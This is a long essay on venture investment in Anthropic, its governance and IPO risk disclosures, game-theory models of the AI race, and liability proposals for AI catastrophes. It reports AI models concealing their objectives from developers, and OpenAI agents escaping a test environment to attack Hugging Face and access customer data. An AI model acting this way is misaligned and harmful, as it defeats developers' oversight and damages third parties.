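The best returns went to firms that invested while Anthropic was still unproven. When Menlo first invested in 2023, Anthropic had no revenue and no product on sale. Bessemer Venture Partners, whose stake was worth about $10 billion at the offer price, warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money.

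Later investments generally have less upside, as Farina and colleagues warn, but Anthropic was an exception. Notable Capital put about 10 percent of the US part of its fund into Anthropic in March 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Faisal (2026) reports in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* that the stake is now worth roughly 15 times its cost. At that value, it would return one and a half times the money in the US part of the fund even if every other investment there failed.

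### Why most funds still hold their shares

Anthropic had considered letting existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO, along with longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. In the end they sold very little, largely because of the lock-ups.

Some firms also seem to want to stay invested. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* describes venture investors keeping their shares. Sequoia bought more in the IPO at $83, which is much better evidence of patience than not selling during a lock-up.

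The usual ten-year fund term gives these funds little reason to sell quickly. Spark led its first Anthropic round in 2023, so a fund that was new then would have more than six years left. A fund near its end can also give listed shares to its limited partners, who then choose when to sell. But venture partners may become less willing to wait as the lock-ups expire. Matt Murphy, who led Menlo's investment, told CNBC that a venture firm's job is "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments."

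### How one stake pays for the next fund

Menlo benefited before the listing. In June 2026, when its Anthropic stake was worth about $14 billion on paper, it raised $3 billion, the most in its 50-year history (Dina 2026, *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund*). A 2 percent annual fee on the $3 billion would bring the firm $60 million a year. Research on fundraising would predict this, since a steep rise in valuation took the place of cash returned to investors.

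At the offer price, Menlo's profit on Anthropic would be about $21 billion. If Menlo charges the usual 20 percent carried interest on all of it, its partners would receive $4.2 billion, seven times the fees from ten years of the new funds. Menlo's terms are private, though, and it made part of the investment through a special-purpose vehicle, a fund set up for a single deal. That vehicle may charge less.

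Menlo struggled to raise money for that vehicle. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Murphy, Anthropic would not let Menlo share Anthropic's financial forecasts with prospective investors. Murphy worried for more than a month that the deal would fail. Menlo eventually raised over $500 million according to Murphy, or $750 million according to Reuters. Three of the vehicle's backers have each gained more than $1 billion.

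Menlo's managing partner, Shawn Carolan, called the investment a "bet-the-firm moment". A firm in that position has concentrated its risk rather than spread it over thirty companies. Menlo's partners chose to take that risk, but they had good reason to worry that Anthropic might fail.

*押寶AI巨頭Anthropic奏效！Menlo Ventures成功募資30億美元新基金* (楊, 2026) reports that Menlo now plans more large, late investments of the same kind. Other investors are also looking for the next Anthropic. Murphy counts more than 70 new AI model developers, many of which raised $1 billion in their first major round, and expects most of them to end badly. A fund can tolerate those failures as long as one of the companies it backed succeeds, but the public faces more companies racing to build powerful systems, many without the money to pay for a serious accident. This may be a more important effect of power-law returns than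 any pressure that investors put on Anthropic.

### Who can steer Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
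| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share, within the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's members are supposed to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, controls OpenAI and also owns a large part of it. The trust gains nothing from a gamble that pays off, so it has no option-like reason to favor one.

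The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left for the trust to take over. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is. That status lets its directors accept a costly delay for the public's sake, but doesn't clearly oblige them to.

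Venture funds have very little formal power in this arrangement. 金融界 estimated, using a valuation slightly below the offer's, that the main venture holders own $100 billion of stock. If they own that much at the offer price, they have about 1.2 billion shares and, assuming all are Class A, about 8 percent of the general votes. Menlo alone would have less than 2 percent. Even if every other Class A shareholder joined the venture holders, the founders could outvote them with their single share, and none of these votes would count toward electing the trust's directors.

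They do have one seat on the board, held by Yasmin Razavi, the partner who led Spark's investment and the only investor among the directors. A director can raise objections and see information that other shareholders can't, but there is no public record of Razavi pressing Anthropic to go faster or slower.

Groups without a vote can also influence a company's decisions, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did after Altman's dismissal. Amazon and Google together own about 28.4 percent of Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, which it could not easily replace. Fortune put the average employee's shares at more than $40 million, so staff could lose a great deal from a decision that damages the company.

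Anthropic needs to grow rapidly to pay its suppliers, whether its shareholders are venture funds or cautious pension funds. According to Lee, it has $498 billion of computing commitments that it can't cancel, about seven times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

### How much of the money came from venture funds

Anthropic raised about $141 billion before it listed, according to Mowshowitz. Menlo, Lightspeed, Iconiq, Sequoia and Sound together invested about $13.5 billion, or just under 10 percent. The total for venture firms is higher because Spark, Bessemer and others have not disclosed what they invested. But Iconiq, which also manages money for rich families, accounts for nearly half of the $13.5 billion.

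Other investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025 included BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan (Anthropic, 2025). GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, said that it and the mutual fund manager Capital Group were among the leaders of a later round. Anthropic then raised another $117.6 billion from the public and the seven technology companies in a single week, which lowered the five firms' share of all its funding to about 5 percent.

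Carried interest and fund terms can therefore explain the incentives behind only a small part of Anthropic's capital. Early money mattered more than its amount suggests, because Anthropic might not have survived 2023 and 2024 without it. But the funds that provided it had the most influence when the company was small and its models were much less dangerous.

### What the prospectus tells investors about catastrophe

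The risk section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length alone proves little, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves against later shareholder lawsuits, but some of the content is unusual.

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work. Anthropic's models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which the company says may reduce its ability to measure whether they are safe.

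Anthropic's models might improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says more safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

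Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". It presents this judgment-proof problem as a risk to its shareholders, but victims would bear most of any uninsured damage beyond what the company owns.

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects to this way of counting. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), he argues that harms such as lost jobs and rogue AI agents appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on how its products could harm everyone else. One of his examples is the loss of skills among workers who rely on AI, which he says is missing from the prospectus.

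The criticism is fair, but it applies to prospectuses in general. They are meant to inform people who are about to buy shares, so focusing on those people is not evidence that Anthropic's managers ignore everyone else. Mowshowitz complains instead that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, even investors got a milder account than the company's leaders believe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

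### What a 1 percent chance of ruin costs the owners

Anthropic's high value is a reason to expect its owners to be careful. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 1 percent chance of ruin is an expected loss of $17.5 billion for them, about 25 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Even owners who cared only about money would pay $10 billion for safety measures that removed this risk.

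The same calculation works for each group of owners. Menlo's $22 billion stake would lose $220 million on average, including about $42 million of the partners' carried interest. An employee with $40 million of shares would lose $400,000 on average, but would probably dislike the risk more than that figure suggests because so much of their wealth is in one company.

Menlo's returns are also so far above the level at which carried interest begins that the carry no longer rewards risk for its own sake. The listing should have ended the venture investors' liquidation preferences too, since preferred shares normally convert to common stock when a company goes public.

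Anthropic has a lot to lose, unlike the small Texas drillers, so there is good reason to expect it to behave differently from them. It also has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful, since it warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt its business.

But the incentive depends on somebody noticing the risk. Anthropic's share price rose 35 percent between November 25 and December 2. If the chance of ruin rose from 1 to 2 percent, the price should fall by about 1 percent, which would be impossible to see among movements of that size. Investors are therefore unlikely to punish the company for a small increase in a rare danger, so the founders and directors have to care about it themselves.

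### What the owners' losses leave out

A disaster that did $20 trillion of damage would cost the owners at most $1.75 trillion. A 1 percent chance of such a disaster therefore costs them at most $17.5 billion on average, compared with $200 billion for society as a whole.

A high valuation can give owners a strong reason to be careful, but after a disaster, victims could collect much less than the owners lost. Most of Anthropic's market value comes from expected future profits, and those expectations would vanish after a disaster. Mowshowitz says the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. The money from the listing brings the total to about $249 billion, or 1.2 percent of the damage, and suppliers with computing contracts could also have claims on it.

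A high valuation also deters owners from some kinds of risk much more than from others. The table shows the largest added chance of ruin that owners would accept for each of two gains if they cared only about the average result.

| Value of the company | For a gain of $10 billion | For a gain of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| $500 billion | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| $1.75 trillion | 0.6% | 4.8% |

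A company could save money by cutting its safety budget, but a very valuable company has little reason to risk everything for that saving. It could also benefit from releasing a model before a rival does. The company's size doesn't affect this second incentive, because a lead that raises its value by 5 percent is worth more dollars to a bigger company. At $1.75 trillion, the gain would be $87.5 billion, five times the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of ruin. If ruin meant $20 trillion of damage, owners who accepted a 4.8 percent chance of it would be accepting more than $950 billion in expected harm.

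Anthropic describes a race of this kind in its filing, according to Mowshowitz. He reads its business plan as depending on AI that helps to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If he is right, the people in charge won't stop while others continue, even though they take the danger seriously and have a fortune at stake.

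## Proposals to make AI developers and their owners pay for catastrophes

A company that expects its rivals to carry on may gain little by stopping alone. Economists' models of this problem suggest that only an enormous penalty would make such a company wait. Most proposals for making developers pay would charge much less.

### Why companies may race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a disaster, which would hurt every company whichever one built it. As more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of companies, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies keep racing.

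A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. The winner's prize is worth $1 trillion, and every company is equally likely to win. In a disaster, each company's owners would lose the equivalent of $4 trillion, counting their lives and other property. The chance of disaster is 12 percent with two companies, 17 percent with three, 20 percent with four and 22 percent with five.

| Companies in the race | Winner's average payoff | Average payoff if a company stays in | Average payoff if it leaves |
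|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +$150 billion | −$403 billion | −$480 billion |
| 4 | $0 | −$600 billion | −$680 billion |
| 5 | −$100 billion | −$724 billion | −$800 billion |

The critical number of companies here is four. With five, even the winner loses on average, and everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one company left, the chance of disaster would only fall from 22 to 20 percent. That reduction is worth $80 billion to the company's owners, while the chance they would give up of winning the prize is worth $156 billion. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a disaster would affect the companies whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate."

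These owners race even after considering everything they would lose in a disaster, so the race doesn't depend on carried interest, fund terms or limited liability. But owners who cared only about their shares would race more willingly. If a disaster cost them only a $500 billion company, each of the five companies would gain $46 billion on average by racing, and none would want to call off the whole race, because that would leave it with nothing.

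More money for each company always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on the number of companies. Below the critical number, extra money can improve safety because it pays for safety work as well as AI development, while above that number it makes disaster more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Venture capital does nearly the opposite when it funds dozens of new model developers.

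*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each choose how tightly to restrict their technology, where the least restricted technology determines the chance of disaster. In the model, the danger is greatest with two rivals. When *N* equal developers compete, the advantage from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1) / *N*². This is 0.25 for two developers and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. A newcomer adds no danger in this model unless it is more reckless than everyone else. Whether a crowded industry is safer therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the whole industry's haste or from its least careful developer.

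In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win, relative to its fear of disaster, determines how much restraint the whole group can sustain. If the model is right, venture investors who make just one leading developer more reckless would make the others more reckless too.

### How large a penalty would make waiting worthwhile

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates the penalty needed to stop two players from deploying AGI too early. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins an AI worth *V*, provided that it is safe, which has probability π. If the AI isn't safe, each player loses *D*. When the winner takes everything, the average payoffs are

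Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The player wants to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however severe the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player $5 trillion.

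| Who decides | Smallest value at which they deploy the AI |
|---|---|
| A player who expects the rival to deploy otherwise | $111 billion |
| A player with no rival | $667 billion |
| Both players acting together | $1,222 billion |

If the AI is worth $400 billion, the leader loses $240 billion on average, but the follower loses $500 billion. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region because it raises the second threshold but not the first.

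A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. Tan shows that if the leader had to pay 2*D*, or $10 trillion in this example, whenever its AI proved unsafe, it would wait as long as both players together would want. Even then, it would deploy while expecting to lose $500 billion, because following would be just as bad. Tan concedes that nobody could put up such a sum, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help. In this example, a $100 billion penalty would help very little, raising the first threshold only from $111 billion to $122 billion.

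In Tan's formula, the leader pays a penalty only if the AI proves unsafe. Tan recommends a stricter policy, under which the leader would post a deposit and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Because a leader that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose the money, a $1 trillion deposit would have the same effect as the $10 trillion penalty.

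A player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's is harder to deter from deploying it. If the player believes its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and the rival's has an 88 percent chance, deploying first seems to avoid $100 billion of expected loss. That equals the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy its AI even if the AI earned nothing. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

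Tan's two players are states, such as the United States and China, and no regulator could collect a deposit from both. The result also assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. A player's loss from disaster would matter again if waiting might persuade its rival to wait too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can keep changing their speed. When the companies are level, both pause unless their technology is too far ahead of what safety work can handle, in which case they race.

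Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how a shared speed limit would affect the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his scenario, if three companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would cut the chance only to 54 percent. The 75 percent and most of the other inputs are assumptions, so these figures are useful for comparing policies but not for forecasting.

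Some developers seem to want a common limit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues point out that a company can want such a limit for selfish reasons, since the limit would let it spend more on safety without falling behind.

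### Damages that nobody survives to collect

Liability usually deters a company by threatening to make it pay after it does harm. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no victim would sue, no court would order damages and no shareholder would pay them. An insurer could promise to pay $10 trillion in the event of human extinction at little cost to itself, because it would never have to pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) notes that governments couldn't pay then either.

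Financial markets wouldn't signal the risk of human extinction. Investors would demand no extra interest for that risk on a bond that became worthless if humanity died out, because their other investments would be of no use to them then either.

A financial deterrent against extinction therefore has to take money from the company while people are still alive, either before it does something dangerous or after a smaller accident. Tan argues that a company can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so a penalty for unsafe deployment discourages it from risking either kind of failure. This works only if the same precautions prevent both. For example, better protection of customers' data could prevent many lawsuits without reducing the danger from an AI that deceives its developers.

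van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose safety regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. Judges also sometimes limit damages for very large disasters because they consider enormous liability unfair. But van der Merwe and colleagues want to keep both, partly because courts can respond to new kinds of carelessness before regulators have updated their rules.

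### A $10 billion loss at a $1 billion company

Most proposals for making developers pay work better for disasters that people survive. Suppose a developer with $1 billion of assets starts a project with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and the harm occurs. A court would hold the developer liable for the full $10 billion unless the law caps its liability.

| Proposal | Who pays the victims | When the money comes | Left unpaid |
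|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Company, $1 billion | After the harm | $9 billion |
| Proportionate shareholder liability | Company, $1 billion; shareholders, $2.8 billion | After the harm | $6.2 billion |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | Company, $1 billion | After the harm, with extra damages for any earlier accident | $9 billion |
| Compulsory insurance, capped at $5 billion | Insurers, $5 billion | After the harm, from premiums charged before it | $5 billion |
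| Government insurance | Company, $1 billion; government, $9 billion | After the harm, with fees charged before it | Nothing |
| Shared residual liability | Company, $1 billion; other developers, $9 billion | After the harm | Nothing |
| Catastrophe bond of $4 billion | Company, $1 billion; bond investors, $4 billion | Bond investors deposit their money before the harm | $5 billion |

#### Charging the shareholders

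Only Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal would make investors liable because they own shares. They would owe the company's unpaid $9 billion in proportion to their holdings. Under the table's assumptions, founders and staff own 40 percent of the company, venture funds 40 percent and a large technology company 20 percent. The first two groups would owe $3.6 billion each, but the founders and staff have only $100 million of other wealth and the funds only $900 million. The technology company could pay its full $1.8 billion, nearly two-thirds of what the victims would collect from shareholders.

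The rule would therefore change the behavior of rich corporate investors most. They could respond by checking the developer's safety work more closely, or by lending the developer money or selling it computing power instead of buying shares. The rule would also give venture funds a reason to keep little of their own money where a court could seize it.

#### Punishing smaller accidents

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when a company causes a survivable accident linked to an uninsurable risk. Suppose a project has a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would leave $9 billion of harm the company couldn't pay for, which is an expected loss of $9 million. Suppose it also has a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that would do $10 million of harm. If the smaller accident happened, a court would add $90 million in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation,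 because a 10 percent chance of paying $90 million equals the expected loss of $9 million.

These punitive damages could make a developer careful before any disaster occurred, even one that nobody would survive. But they raise no money for the disaster's victims, and the developer pays nothing extra if the disaster happens before any smaller accident. The judgment-proof problem also returns when the possible loss is large enough. A 0.1 percent chance of $20 trillion of damage would call for $200 billion in punitive damages after the same small accident, 200 times what the company has.

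American courts would probably resist such awards. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $90 million award is nine times the compensation, but the $200 billion award is 20,000 times. Trout adds that courts would have to guess how closely an accident was linked to a catastrophe, and that developers might consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety research.

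#### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) instead proposes rules modeled on those for nuclear power. A developer would be liable for a catastrophe even if it had been careful, but only up to a cap, and would have to insure against that liability. For example, if the risk of a catastrophe were 0.1 percent, $5 billion of cover would cost $5 million plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

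The premium would help with developers who don't believe in the danger. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risk, because they are the most willing to go ahead. The threat of future damages won't worry them, but they would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

Insurers could also supervise developers. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect the nuclear plants it provides with liability cover, and shares their recommendations. The nuclear industry's safety institute also inspects plants. When one utility's chief executive ignored its warnings, it took them to the board and had him removed. AI insurers would start with much less knowledge and may not understand how a new model could fail. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues, competition already encourages AI companies to prevent many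 ordinary accidents, but they neglect research on rare, catastrophic ones. An insurer would have to pay for that research itself or require developers to do it.

In the example, the law caps liability at $5 billion and insurers pay all of it, so the company keeps its own $1 billion while victims go without half of their compensation. Trout considers a cap necessary to keep premiums affordable, and argues that a cap well above what the company itself could pay is still better than ordinary liability. Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could exceed the insurance industry's entire capacity, so there may be no cap high enough for the worst cases.

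Under Trout's plan, the developer's liability would also be exclusive, so victims couldn't sue anyone else. This would simplify claims and make insurance cheaper, but it would protect investors and partners more than current law does. If such a rule had covered the harm in the Character.AI case, Garcia couldn't have sued Google.

#### The government as insurer

Trout proposes a government scheme for losses that no private insurer would cover, with a fee for each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. Under the survey's method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, people are paid more for answers that prove more common than other respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty when most of the others are honest. A developer would still have a reason to understate the risk to lower its own fee, so Trout suggests that the government exclude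 the developer's answer when calculating that fee.

The company in the example would pay $9 million in advance for the $9 billion it couldn't cover. If experts gave the same project a 0.1 percent chance of a $20 trillion disaster, the fee would be about $20 billion and the company couldn't train the model. The scheme could deter a project that might kill everyone, because the fee is due before the project starts. Its weakness is that the fee depends on the experts' estimate, and nobody has the experience to know whether that estimate is right. If they put the chance at 0.01 percent instead, the fee would fall to $2 billion.

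#### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer couldn't. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. If the developer left $9 billion unpaid, a company with 40 percent of the other companies' measured risk would owe $3.6 billion.

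The idea has precedents. When an American insurer fails, other insurers in the state help to pay its customers through a guaranty association. Nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident, up to about $16 billion. Friedman hopes that sharing costs would lead AI companies to watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools that make models safer. To stop a company from relying on its rivals' money, he would normally make the rivals pay only after the company had spent everything it had.

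Tan's model points to a drawback that Friedman doesn't discuss. If a company that holds back must pay for the leader's accident, holding back becomes less attractive. In the example, the leader can lose only $1 billion in damages and the rest of the industry $9 billion. The scheme could therefore speed up a race unless the companies, which would now have a stake in each other's safety, slowed down together. They would need access to rivals' secrets to do that well, and an exemption from competition law might help.

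#### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors unusually high interest in return for the risk of losing their money if a specified disaster occurs. Their money is held in a separate fund until the bond ends, so compensation for victims doesn't depend on the company's finances. In the example, investors deposit $4 billion, and the company pays them at least $4 million for the 0.1 percent risk of losing it, on top of ordinary interest.

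Unlike shareholders under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, these investors know the most they can lose and have already deposited it. But a bond that pays out only after a disaster can't deter one that would kill everyone, so Tan would have it pay out when a company deploys an AI without a safety certificate. This requires a certificate that measures the danger properly. And if only outside investors lose money, the company has little reason to wait for the certificate.

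### SB 1047 and the investors who opposed it

California nearly created a much more modest form of liability in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage.

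The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or at most $20 million for a model that used $200 million of computing power, in addition to any damages. If a company worth $1 billion had caused $10 billion in losses, the victims would still have gone without about $9 billion. The bill did not require insurance, and its main effect would have come from the safety duties.

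One clause could have made some owners liable. It would have required courts to hold all affiliated companies liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have stopped the state from recovering money. The clause targeted the kind of protection that the Bestfoods ruling gave parent companies. An independent venture fund with a fifth of the shares probably wouldn't have counted as an affiliate.

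Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against the bill, and so did Y Combinator, which invests small sums in many very young companies. More than 100 startup founders signed a letter that Y Combinator organized. Opponents argued that vague duties would favor large companies with many lawyers and that developers might stop publishing models that startups could use and modify. Some also claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that this was false and that the criminal penalty was for knowingly lying to the state.

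The argument about published models deserves serious consideration. Few startups could spend $100 million on training one model, but thousands build products on models that Meta and others give away. If Meta had stopped publishing its models for fear of being sued, those startups would have suffered even though the law didn't apply to them. Rules about paying for harm can also drive out small companies, as they did among Texas drillers. But the small drillers that left had the worst records, and a fund with dozens of startups would oppose a rule that kept those startups out of the market even if the rule made the public safer.

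The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The veto can't be attributed to investors alone, since Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Newsom said he objected because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was almost the reverse of the argument about startups. Anthropic, which also had venture investors, had told him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

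In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require outside audits or make developers pay for a catastrophe, though victims can still sue under ordinary law.

By then the dispute had moved into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group favors a single national policy over separate state laws, and one of its early targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards. Investors' money therefore funded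 both sides, although Andreessen Horowitz was spending its own money, while Anthropic's venture backers had little say in how the company spent theirs.

### The law in late 2026

Without a special law on AI catastrophes, American victims mostly depend on state tort law. They usually have to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. Courts could instead treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town, and hold a developer liable even if it took reasonable care. But van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would make it easier to sue over AI as a defective product, but it targets the companies that develop or deploy AI.

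The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, joined it in September 2026 and promised to accept safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race.

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test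 and had accessed five customer datasets.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly.

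Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). This allegation is close to the charge that venture money encourages haste, but it concerns the company and doesn't trace its decisions to investors. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

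The attorney general's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, per defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. A court could count violations more broadly, for example by treating every misleading statement as one. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. Those demands could matter more than the penalties, because they would take away what the company gained from moving fast.

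Like Weil's proposal, the suit penalizes a company for an accident that did limited harm but could have been a sign of worse to come. But California isn't asking for damages based on the chance of a catastrophe, so a developer that expects similar suits still wouldn't have to pay for most of that risk.

The state has named two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation controls the company and owned about a quarter of its stock after the 2025 conversion. The state has not named Microsoft, which owned slightly more, or any venture firm. The complaint allows for up to 100 unnamed defendants, so the state could add others if it found evidence against them.

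In a separate case, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for what he did as OpenAI's founder and chief executive. Neither that case nor any of the laws and bills described here would make an outside investor pay merely for owning shares. Investors would lose money only if a penalty, a court order or lost profits lowered the value of their shares.
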